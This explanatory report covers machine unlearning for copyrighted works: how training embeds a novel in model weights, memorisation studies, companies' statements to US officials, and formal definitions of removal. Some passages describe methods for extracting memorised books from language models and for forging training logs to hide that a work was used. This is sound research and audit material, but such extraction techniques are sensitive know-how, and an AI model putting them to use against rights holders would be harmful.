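# Removing the influence of a particular work from a trained AI model

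## How a work leaves its mark on a model

Companies build generative AI models, which produce text, pictures or music, by training them on very large collections of existing works. Many authors and artists learn only afterwards that their work was included, and some then ask the company to remove it from the model. Machine unlearning is researchers' term for any procedure meant to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. The changes such a procedure would have to undo depend on what training does with a work.

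The models in this report are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a fixed structure and a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Programmers design the structure, but the weights start out random, so the network's output is meaningless at first. Training then changes the weights a little at a time until the output is useful.

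### One novel in training

*Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by the American writer Richard Kadrey, is in Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) traces the collection to an unauthorised file-sharing source. Meta trained its Llama language models on Books3, and Kadrey later sued. Developers filter and clean collections like this one before training, and the cleaning sometimes removes the lines that name a work's author or owner.

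Software then turns the text into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes a procedure in which the software joins the tokens of all the documents into one stream and cuts it into blocks of equal length, for instance 4,096 tokens. A 100,000-word novel would fill a little over thirty such blocks, and the cuts can fall in the middle of a chapter or a sentence.

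At every position in a block, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The Copyright Office illustrates the step with a line from *Pride and Prejudice*: after "There are few", the right answer is "people". The measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. If that probability was 1%, the loss is about 4.6; if it was 90%, the loss is about 0.1. Training lowers the loss by changing each weight according to a short rule, which has the name gradient descent:

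w_new = w_old − η × gradient

Here w_old is the value of one weight before the step, and w_new is its value after it. The gradient is the slope of the loss for that weight: how fast the loss would rise if this weight went up slightly while all the others stayed put. The minus sign moves the weight the opposite way, towards a lower loss. The Greek letter η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. With a weight of 0.5, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the new weight is 0.4998. The same calculation runs for all the weights at once, so one bad prediction in one sentence of *Sandman Slim* can nudge billions of numbers, most of them by next to nothing. (Current training commonly uses refinements of the rule that adapt the step to each weight.)

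In practice, each training step draws on several texts. Calculating the gradient over the whole dataset before every step would take far too much computation, so the software averages it over a small random batch of blocks. A page of Kadrey's novel may share its batch with a tax guide and a forum thread, and the step that follows depends on all three. The next step starts from the weights that this one produced. By the end of training, the effects of the novel and every other text are combined in the same weights, so nobody can simply subtract one book afterwards.

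This first long run on a very large dataset is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training that adjusts the model, for example to follow instructions, and it usually needs far less data. The boundary between the two is loose; the U.S. Copyright Office notes that Apple trained its models in several stages on different mixtures of data. Meta released Llama 3 with open weights, which anyone could download, copy and alter, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. Whatever a novel leaves in the weights during pretraining can therefore pass into models that the original developer does not control.

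Many image generators are diffusion models, which *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes as nothing more than noise removers. The training software adds a random amount of noise to a picture and has the network predict that noise, usually with the picture's caption as a further input. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added, and the software again moves the weights against the gradient. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of many rounds, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. An illustration, like a novel, leaves its mark through small changes to the weights, but these changes connect visual features with the words of the caption, which may include the artist's name.

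### What remains when training ends

The most obvious trace of a work is its file in the training data. *Sandman Slim* is still in the dataset and in every other copy of Books3, where anyone with access can find and delete it. Deleting the file does not change existing models.

A model may also memorise a training work, which means it can reproduce the work, or long passages of it, nearly word for word or pixel for pixel. For a memorised passage of text, the weights make each successive token so probable that the model reproduces the passage when given the right opening words, even though the weights contain no text that a person could read.

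The rest of the novel's influence is a diffuse contribution to the model's general skill, facts and style. Kadrey's sentences, like those of many other writers, pushed the weights towards ordinary English grammar and the speech of hard-boiled narrators. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls such patterns latent, meaning that they arise across many pieces of training data and that no one can cleanly pick out the weights that carry one work's share.

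AI companies and publishers gave the Copyright Office opposite accounts of whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Google wrote that the model contains no copy of its training data, while publishers pointed to outputs that matched their works almost exactly. The Office quotes the researchers A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who reconcile the two accounts by arguing that the patterns in a model can be "highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between". A memorised passage is a highly specific pattern, and it is for the courts to decide whether it makes the model a copy in the legal sense.

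### Why some passages survive intact

A large language model can memorise some of its training text even if, on average, it predicts new text almost as well. Developers had long taken that small average difference to mean that models memorised next to nothing. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed otherwise in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large quantity of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 samples they suspected were memorised, and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 were word-for-word training text, some of it from a single document.

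*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured what makes memorisation more likely. The researchers took passages from the Pile, a public dataset that includes Books3, and gave the opening of each to GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

Passages with only a few copies in the dataset were seldom reproduced, and the share reproduced rose steadily as the number of copies multiplied, up to about 900. This is probably because, under the update rule, each further copy pushes the weights in much the same direction. Copies accumulate when websites quote a famous line and when developers deliberately sample more often from collections they think are good.

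Larger models also reproduced more of the test passages, with a tenfold increase in weights adding 19 percentage points. Better guessing does not explain this increase. A GPT-Neo model completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases.

Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share of sampled passages that the largest model reproduced from 33% to 65%. The model's weights were the same, so a test with short prompts can miss text it has memorised. *Shared Path* (2025) reports the same effect in multilingual models, with a few exceptions. The 2022 sample deliberately favoured repeated passages, so its percentages don't apply to a whole dataset. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the largest model memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

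Pictures follow a similar pattern. Nasr and colleagues generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They found near-copies of 109 training images among the 175 million pictures, and most of those 109 had at least 100 duplicates in the training data. Repetition is not strictly necessary, however. They also recovered 3 of the 500 most unusual training images from Imagen, a larger Google model, although each of the 3 occurred only once in the training data.

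### How much of a particular book a model can hold

An average over a dataset shows little about any one book, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took 200 titles from Books3, half at random and half by choice, including bestsellers, obscure books and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 open-weight models on these books, all from 2024 or earlier.

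The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. They used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and computed the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens, so it is usually very small. Even if the model gave each correct token a 90% chance, the probability of the full continuation would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

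To check whether lucky guesses could reach the threshold, they ran the same test on books from 2025, which the Llama models could not have trained on. For one such novel, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached even a ten-trillionth of one per cent with 50-token prompts, so the threshold is cautious.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B (70B means 70 billion weights) memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. The table shows how much memorisation can vary between books in the same model, and between models for the same book, at two stricter thresholds.

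| Model | *Harry Potter*, passages at 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, passages at 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, passages at 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, passages at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. Size explains only part of the spread, because the two Llama models are nearly equal in size and the newer one holds far more of *Harry Potter*. Coverage also differs between companies' models. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, it was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with roughly 4% and 6% in models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

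Extracting short passages does not prove that a model can reproduce a whole book, so Cooper and colleagues tested this with *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a search method that looks for the most likely continuation, then fed the model's own output back to it as the next prompt. They supplied no more of the text, except for a chapter heading where the model tended to stop. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books in the study.

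Low scores need more careful interpretation than high ones because they can miss memorized text. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The method also misses a passage that the model reproduces with one word changed. A follow-up paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), allowed for small differences, and the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from one open model rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages with no measurable risk of verbatim extraction had a probability of near-verbatim extraction above 85%.

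A request for removal can therefore mean very different things for two novels in the same dataset. J. K. Rowling's book can be extracted almost in full from Llama 3.1 70B, while these tests extracted almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*. If longer prompts would not extract more, nearly all of that novel's mark on the model is diffuse.

### Opting out before and after training

An opt-out is a rights holder's refusal to let developers train on a work. If a developer receives an opt-out before training and honours it, the file stays out of the dataset and doesn't affect the model's weights, although quotations and other copies in the data still may. A retroactive opt-out arrives after a model has trained on the work. The developer can still delete the file and leave it out of the next model's training data, but this doesn't change the existing model's weights.

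## What Stability AI, Adobe and OpenAI have said

Many accounts report that AI companies say they cannot remove a work from a trained model. This could mean that no method can do it, that existing methods do not yet work reliably, or that a reliable method, such as training the model again without the work, costs too much to use for one request. The company may also simply mean that it will leave the work out the next time it trains a model. The differences matter to an author who asks for removal, who can argue about who should pay if the obstacle is expense, or ask again later if the methods are not yet reliable.

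Stability AI, Adobe and OpenAI mostly discussed future training with US officials in the hearings, letters and written answers from 2023 and 2024 described below. Other people made the strongest statements about removal.

### Stability AI's answer to the Senate

Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI and copyright on 12 July 2023. He said that artists could search the public dataset for their pictures and ask the company to leave them out. He also said the company had received such requests for more than 160 million images and was incorporating them into upcoming training. The transcript appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024).

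Senator Alex Padilla of California asked Brooks how a system can "unlearn" inputs if the request comes after training. He said he meant the technical process, not how an artist submits the request.

Brooks said that Stability AI already filtered its training data to remove unsafe content and reduce bias, and that it was starting to remove the works of people who had opted out. It then trained some new models from scratch on the new dataset. Other releases were only fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and Brooks said that these "may have the same kind of basic knowledge" from the original training. He said that a lot of work on unlearning was under way. For the time being, the company took in the opt-outs, retrained and released a new model.

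Brooks promised to leave works out of the next training run and said that unlearning was still a research topic. He did not say that it was impossible, and he gave no costs or test results. He was describing research as of July 2023, so his answer is weak evidence about the methods available in 2026.

His remark about fine-tuned versions shows a limit of the promise. Suppose an illustrator opts out in June and the company releases a new version in September. If the company trained that version from scratch on filtered data, her pictures had no direct effect on it. But if it fine-tuned the old model, the new weights started from values that her pictures had helped to set, and filtering the new data did not undo that. She cannot tell from the version number alone which method the company used.

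Others at the hearing used stronger language. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on Marvel films, had told the senators earlier that trained models "cannot forget" and that unlearning procedures were making no progress. She attributed this to machine learning experts and said she had no expertise of her own. The claim supports her argument that developers should need an artist's consent before training. Padilla replied to Brooks that hundreds or thousands of requests a day would soon make compliance "unfeasible". A summary of the hearing could lead readers to mistake either remark for an admission by the company.

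Senator Thom Tillis followed up with 22 written questions, none of them about unlearning. In *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*, Brooks (2023) repeated that the company would honour the opt-outs in upcoming training. He also wrote that a trained model does not retain the images it has learned from. This is wrong as a general statement, since *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had reported recovering near-copies of some training images from Stable Diffusion. Elsewhere, Brooks listed "mitigating defective behavior such as overfitting" among the steps that developers can take. Overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, can lead to memorisation, but Brooks did not connect it with requests for removal.

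Stability AI had an interest in putting things this way. It was facing copyright lawsuits, and Brooks twice declined to comment on matters in litigation. The company's position was that training is fair use, a US legal doctrine that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission, and that its models learn general patterns without storing works. Offering to make a finished model unlearn particular pictures would have suggested that the model retained something of them, which would have been hard to reconcile with that position. Leaving pictures out of the next dataset did not suggest this, and the company was going to train new models anyway. This is an inference from the company's situation, not a reason Brooks gave.

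### The Copyright Office asks everyone

On 30 August 2023, seven weeks after the hearing, the U.S. Copyright Office put Padilla's question to the public in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, a notice inviting written comments. Question 7.3 asked whether a model can "unlearn" what it gained from a particular piece of training material and, if so, whether this is economically feasible. It also asked whether there are ways to do this other than retraining.

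The wording distinguishes what is possible from what is affordable, which the usual paraphrase of the companies' position does not. It also treats retraining as a form of unlearning, so a developer that still had its training data and could afford to retrain would find it hard to defend a claim that unlearning is simply impossible. Question 6.4 covered part of this condition, whether developers keep their training materials after training.

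The U.S. Copyright Office did not expect each commenter to address every question, so a company that skipped question 7.3 would not have conceded anything. In its 2025 report on AI training, the Office drew on comments from Stability AI and OpenAI, among others, but it cited two organisations that represent rights holders for the view that developers cannot yet remove works from trained models.

At the end of 2023, the Authors Guild wrote that "technologies do not yet exist that can effectively remove entire works at scale". The Copyright Alliance also wrote at that time that, "to the best of our knowledge", no such technologies existed, but added that they might be on their way. It reported that some sources called removing the effects of training challenging, while others said it was possible but could be expensive. Because both organisations were describing the removal of entire works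 at scale, their statements leave open whether a developer could remove a single book from a single model or weaken the model's ability to quote it.

The Authors Guild was proposing a collective licence that would pay authors for past training, partly on the grounds that nobody could undo that training. The Copyright Alliance was arguing against a law based on opt-outs, which it thought would be useless once a model had trained on a work. The claim that works cannot be removed gives developers a reason to refuse requests, and rights holders a reason to demand consent beforehand or money afterwards. The claim may still be true, but its usefulness to both sides helps explain why so many people repeat it without asking who said it first.

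OpenAI wrote in its comments that the quantity and variety of information on the internet made licensing every copyrightable work there "effectively impossible". Microsoft likewise called it infeasible to obtain consent for enough data, even when the owner of a work is known. Both companies were discussing permission before training, and neither commented in these passages on removing a work's influence from a trained model.

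### Adobe's licensed training data

Adobe responded to artists' objections by choosing its training data differently. It launched its image generator, Firefly, in March 2023. Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, told the Senate in written answers that Firefly's training data consisted of licensed pictures from Adobe Stock (the company's stock photography collection), openly licensed content, and works whose copyright had expired (*Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*).

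At the hearing, Rao gave a slightly different account of what Adobe had used to train Firefly. He told Senator Chris Coons, the chair, that the version then on the web was trained only on the Stock collection, and he described openly licensed and out-of-copyright works as possible additions. By either account, Adobe had not trained Firefly on unlicensed copyrighted pictures scraped from the web.

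Rao was open about the commercial reasons. The dataset was "designed to minimize exposure from legal concerns", and Adobe agreed to indemnify its enterprise users against certain legal claims over works that Firefly generated directly. Many of Adobe's customers are also artists, and offending them could hurt its business. In exchange, Adobe accepted a smaller dataset, and Rao said that reaching the quality the company wanted took extra engineering and testing.

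Adobe did not argue that every developer should have to do the same. Rao asked the government to help AI researchers get the data they need, and named fair use as one possible way. In *Request for Comments on Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (November 2023), a user of Adobe's community forum complained that Adobe's submission to the Copyright Office had defended unlicensed training as fair use. That is the user's reading of the submission, though it fits with what Rao told the Senate.

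A licence allows Adobe to train on a picture but does not affect how training changes the model's weights. Licensed pictures had the same kind of influence on Firefly as scraped pictures had on Stable Diffusion. If a photographer later takes licensed pictures off Adobe Stock, the trained model does not change. None of Tillis's 18 questions to Rao covered this situation, and Rao did not raise it in his answers or say whether Adobe can remove a contributor's work from Firefly.

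Adobe did offer creators generally a "Do Not Train" tag, which is metadata (information attached to a file) meant to stay with a picture wherever it goes. J. Scott Evans, a lawyer at Adobe, presented it in May 2023 at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright on Artificial Intelligence and Visual Arts Listening Session* (2023). He said Adobe hoped the tag would prevent training once the industry had adopted it. The tag works only if websites leave it in the file and the companies that collect training data obey it. Rao therefore wanted Congress to require platforms to preserve such information. Even with full cooperation, a tag can only affect copies that a developer has yet to collect or train on.

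### OpenAI's opt-outs and Media Manager

OpenAI's offers had the same limit. In its comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, it pointed to a way for websites to block GPTBot, its program for collecting web pages. A site's owner adds an instruction to robots.txt, a file that lists the pages such programs should leave alone. OpenAI described this as simple and said many sites had adopted it.

Rights holders replied that they often do not control the websites where copies of their works appear. Richard Kadrey, for example, could block GPTBot from his own site, but he could not edit the robots.txt file of a site where a stranger had posted *Sandman Slim*.

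In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a product that would let creators tell the company which works they owned and whether it could use them for research and training. Three weeks later two of its staff described the product to Copyright Office officials, and OpenAI recorded the conversation in a letter, *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024). According to the letter, Media Manager would identify creators' works anywhere on the internet by how they "appear or are otherwise perceived". Adobe's tag fails if someone strips it from the file, but a system that recognises the picture or text itself would still work. OpenAI planned to launch Media Manager in early 2025 and to offer it worldwide. It was also looking into ways to exchange creators' preferences with other AI companies.

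At the same meeting, OpenAI listed the kinds of website it avoided when collecting data, including sites with paywalls, sites known for piracy, and domains that copyright owners had reported for hosting infringing copies. These exclusions, like Media Manager, act on data before training. A company that can recognise a novel in its training files may still be unable to remove the novel's effect on a trained model's weights. OpenAI did not say in the letter whether it could or would remove works from models it had already trained. On Media Manager, the letter is evidence only of what OpenAI intended in mid-2024.

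OpenAI also stood to gain from keeping the discussion on future training. Authors were suing it at the time, and it was speaking to the office that advises Congress on copyright. With a tool for later models, it could offer rights holders some control without committing to retrain the models it was already selling, which would have been far more expensive. It also told the office that partnerships with rights holders could not supply enough data to train advanced models. OpenAI therefore needed most owners of publicly available works not to opt out.

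## Deciding what counts as removal

Whether a company can remove a novel from a model depends on what the company and the author agree "removal" means. Deleting a file is easy, but producing the model that would have existed without the novel may require repeating the whole training run. People often use "removal" for both of these aims and for several others in between.

### Five possible targets

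A request for removal could have any of these targets, in rough order of strictness:

1. The stored file is gone. The company deletes the novel from its training data, and the existing model stays as it was.
2. The model does not reproduce the text. When a user supplies the opening of a passage, the model no longer continues with the rest, word for word or nearly so.
3. The model has no knowledge of the content. It cannot summarise the plot or answer questions about the characters.
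4. The model does not imitate the style. When a user asks for a page in the author's manner, the result does not resemble her prose.
5. The weights match those of a reference model, which is the model that the same training would have produced without the novel.

The order is only rough, because matching a reference model concerns a model's training history, while reproduction, knowledge and style concern what it can do. A reference model has never trained on the novel, but it may have trained on reviews, fan fiction and an encyclopedia article about it, so it could retell the plot and perhaps quote the opening line. Conversely, a model that refuses every question about the book may still retain the book's full effect in its weights.

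### What a novelist might be complaining about

In July 2023 the Authors Guild objected in an open letter that AI systems "mimic and regurgitate our language, stories, style, and ideas" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2023). The Guild asked developers for consent, credit and fair payment, and more than 15,000 writers and supporters signed the letter. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 59% of novelists said they knew developers had trained language models on their work without permission or payment, and 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income.

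Suppose a fantasy novelist has three complaints: a chatbot reproduces pages of her book, online shops sell AI-written imitations of it, and nobody asked her permission before training the model on it.

The copying would stop if the model no longer reproduced her text. Deleting the stored file would not stop it, because the model does not use the file when it generates text. Researchers could extract almost none of *Sandman Slim*, however, and if the same is true of her book, there may be little copying to stop.

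Competition is harder to deal with. Removing a model's knowledge of her characters would stop it from writing unauthorised sequels, and removing its ability to imitate her style would stop it from producing passable pastiche. But a reader who wants any fantasy novel could still get one, because the model's general skill at fantasy comes from a great many books. Even a reference model would have nearly all of that skill. Some of the lost income in the Cambridge survey was from other work that novelists do to support their writing, and removing a novel from a model would not bring that work back.

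The novelist's complaint about consent is about what the company did, so changing the model's answers does not settle it. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues make this point about personal data in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. If the problem is that someone never agreed to the use of their data, hiding it from users may not fix that. It may also not matter that a model can still infer things about the person from data that others agreed to share. By the same reasoning, a model that matches the reference model would settle the novelist's complaint even if it could still summarise her plot from licensed reviews. Deleting the file would settle it only for future models. Neither would give her the credit or payment that the Guild also asked for.

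### The reference model in mathematical terms

*Making AI Forget You* (2019) gave an early formal definition of the strictest target. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) set out a more recent version. They used it to judge a 2023 competition in which more than a thousand teams tried to make an age-guessing model forget some of the faces in its training data.

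Let D be the whole training dataset and S the forget set, meaning the data to remove. What remains, D∖S, is the retain set. A is the training procedure. U is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model A(D). U satisfies the definition if, for every set R of possible models, both of these hold:

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

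The chance that unlearning produces a model in R must be at most e^ε times the chance that retraining without S does, plus a small allowance δ, and the same bound must hold with the two chances swapped. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data end with slightly different weights. The definition compares probabilities because retraining could therefore produce many different reference models, some more likely than others.

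R can be any group of models, such as those that complete the novel's first paragraph word for word. Suppose that 1% of retrained models do this. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, e^ε is about 1.105, so between roughly 0.8% and 1.2% of unlearned models may do it. If ε is 5, e^ε is about 148, and the upper limit exceeds 100% and so has no effect.

The first inequality excludes procedures that remove too much. If newspapers in the retain set mention the author, nearly every retrained model will be able to identify her, so a procedure fails the test if it makes the model respond that it has no information about her. The second inequality excludes procedures whose models still recite the novel more often than retrained models would.

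When ε = 0, the factor e^ε is 1, and the two probabilities can differ by at most δ. When δ is also 0, they are equal for every possible R. This is exact unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues write that the only known way to achieve it for models such as neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model. Approximate unlearning instead changes the trained weights and accepts a small difference. For most such methods, nobody has proved how small ε and δ are.

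The definition can also be stated as a guessing game in which an examiner receives one model and must say whether it came from retraining or from unlearning. If ε and δ are both 0, no test can do better than chance, however much computing power the examiner has. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, an examiner who makes both kinds of mistake equally often will be wrong at least 47.5% of the time.

The definition depends on what goes into S, which the formula does not specify. If S contains the novel's file but not a second, pirated copy, a procedure can fully satisfy the definition while the novel's text still influences the weights.

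### Why the weights alone cannot prove it

Suppose the company gives the novelist a model and says the model has unlearned her book. An expert generally could not confirm this by examining the weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the same weights can arise with or without a given item in the training data.

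Thudi and colleagues start from the fact that two different training batches can have almost the same average gradient. A company with a full log of its training could find every step whose batch included the novel and substitute a batch that did not. The new log would contain the same weights at every step but no trace of the novel. They call this forging. They compare the model to a Lego castle built with friends' bricks. If two friends own identical bricks, you can't tell from the finished castle whose brick was used.

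Larger batches make forging easier. The chance that a batch's average update lies further than t from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bt²), where σ² is the variance of the updates from single items and b is the number of items in the batch. As b grows, most batches give updates close to the mean, and so close to one another. The researchers tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the chosen image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the resulting weights and the logged ones was about 0.000001.

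If unlearning only means having weights that training without the novel could have produced, a company might meet the requirement by doing nothing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". It is a property of the procedure, and the company can support its claim only by letting an outsider audit that procedure. The formal definition above fits this conclusion, since ε and δ describe everything U might produce and cannot be determined from a single model.

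Later research suggests that forged logs are less dangerous than they seemed. When someone repeats a training step on different hardware, rounding leaves a tiny error. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues found that existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor with the log could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, random sampling is extremely unlikely to find a suitable substitute unless someone has engineered the data for the purpose.

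These results help an auditor who has the training log, but the novelist has at best the weights and often only access to a chatbot. If a model recites a whole chapter, it almost certainly trained on some copy of it, but it may have trained on the chapter even if it recites nothing. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) states that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead.

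### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Many methods called unlearning are forms of output suppression, which stops a model or product from showing certain content without removing the underlying information from the model's weights. In a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are different aims and that neither guarantees the other.

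Suppression is not removal. If a company trains its model to decline requests for the novel, the weights may still encode the passages, and an unusual prompt may make the model reproduce them. Suppression can also depend on keeping information about the work, since a filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him.

The failure in the other direction is more surprising. Suppose a company deletes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man it can find and retrains its image generator from scratch. The dataset may still include photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, as well as pictures of other superheroes and spiders. The new model can generalise from these images and draw something very like him. To prevent this, the company might have to remove everything about comic books and spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That would ruin the model for many other purposes, and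 the company would still have to decide where to stop.

The image generator CommonCanvas is a similar case. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on certain conditions. The dataset contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain personal photographs in which he appears. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues show that the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable likeness.

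A model can also reproduce text after every exact copy has been deleted from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. When the researchers also deleted passages that only partly matched, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the surviving completions were explained by near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments in the training data, and others were predictable, such as sequences of numbers.

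The researchers tested only sequences that the first models had already memorised, so their result does not mean that 40% of a novel would survive retraining. Memorised sequences are often unlike literary prose. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-match experiment on another model, the memorised text included many software licences and other boilerplate. Deleting a single file might change little for a book as widely quoted as *Harry Potter*, but a retrained model would have much less to work from if the novel were obscure and the data held no other copies.

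### The dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers on language models overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for cases where someone specifies a forget set exactly and judges the result, at least approximately, against a model retrained without it. Other researchers also use the term for making certain outputs less likely, scrambling the model's internal representations of a topic, overwriting facts, training the model to refuse, and filtering what users see. Yoon and colleagues consider these methods useful but would call them something else.

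The goal of removing a work's influence depends on policy choices that the training data cannot settle. A request to "forget Stephen King" might cover facts about his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Someone has to choose which of these to include, because a forget set is only a list of data and does not define the scope of the request.

Their other reason is that training affects more than what a model can recite. If a novel made a model slightly better at writing dialogue, a model that has unlearned the novel should lose that improvement, unless the retrained model would have it anyway. A model that merely refuses to discuss the novel keeps the improvement but can still score well on tests that count only wrong or missing answers.

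Other researchers define the term more loosely. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) speak of eliminating the influence of "unlearning targets", which may be particular data or a whole concept. They cite earlier work that tried to stop a model from generating *Harry Potter* content, whether the model had learned it from the books, blog posts or news articles. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note that the person making a request often cannot say which training records taught the model a fact.

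The looser definitions suit a novelist who wants the model to stop retelling her plot. Under the strict definition, a model that learned the plot from reviews in the retain set should still retell it, and Yoon and colleagues accept this. They also accept that retraining the largest models to obtain a reference is often infeasible. They say researchers should then use the best available substitute, such as a version of the model saved before it was trained on the disputed data, or describe their goal as something other than unlearning.

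Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that the result of unlearning can depend on the order in which a model saw its training data. They studied methods that adjust the weights using only the forget set, which are popular because they need little computation. For simplified linear models, they proved that if two models train on the same data in different orders, one common method of this kind drives their predictions further and further apart, so they cannot both end up matching the same reference model. They then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets in four different orders, and applied identical unlearning to each. The effect on the models' accuracy at school mathematics varied by more than 20% with the order. Models were generally slowest to unlearn the data they had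 trained on last.

Yu and colleagues take this as a reason to rethink the definition when the training history is unavailable. It could equally support the stricter definition, since it shows that these low-compute methods cannot be relied on to remove a work's influence. Their result does not cover retraining or methods that also use the retain set.

The two camps disagree more about vocabulary than about evidence. Xu and colleagues use the broad term, but they also distinguish between deleting data, suppressing behaviour, editing facts and changing weights to remove a target. They write that a refusal does not establish removal. Yoon and colleagues would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each came with a stated guarantee and a suitable test. In those terms, the novelist who objects that nobody asked her needs data unlearning, while behaviour unlearning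 might be enough to stop a chatbot from printing her pages.

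## Finding every copy of the work in the training data

Any method of removing data from a model needs a forget set, so removal starts with a search of the training data. If the search misses a copy of a novel, that copy stays in the retain set, and even a model retrained from scratch will learn from it. A search that catches too much leads the developer to delete other people's writing. A developer that kept its training data can search it for the novel directly, while anyone else has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on the novel.

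### Whether the data and records still exist

The search has to cover every stage of training, from pretraining to the last round of fine-tuning. Outsiders can rarely do this. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared open language models and found that only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave complete access to the data from all stages.

Good records can show both whether and when a model trained on a document. The training software for OLMo 2 shuffles the data according to a fixed number, the seed, so anyone with the data and the seed can reproduce the order. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used the data and seed to reconstruct the order of the roughly 12.2 million blocks in a late stage of the 1-billion-weight model's training.

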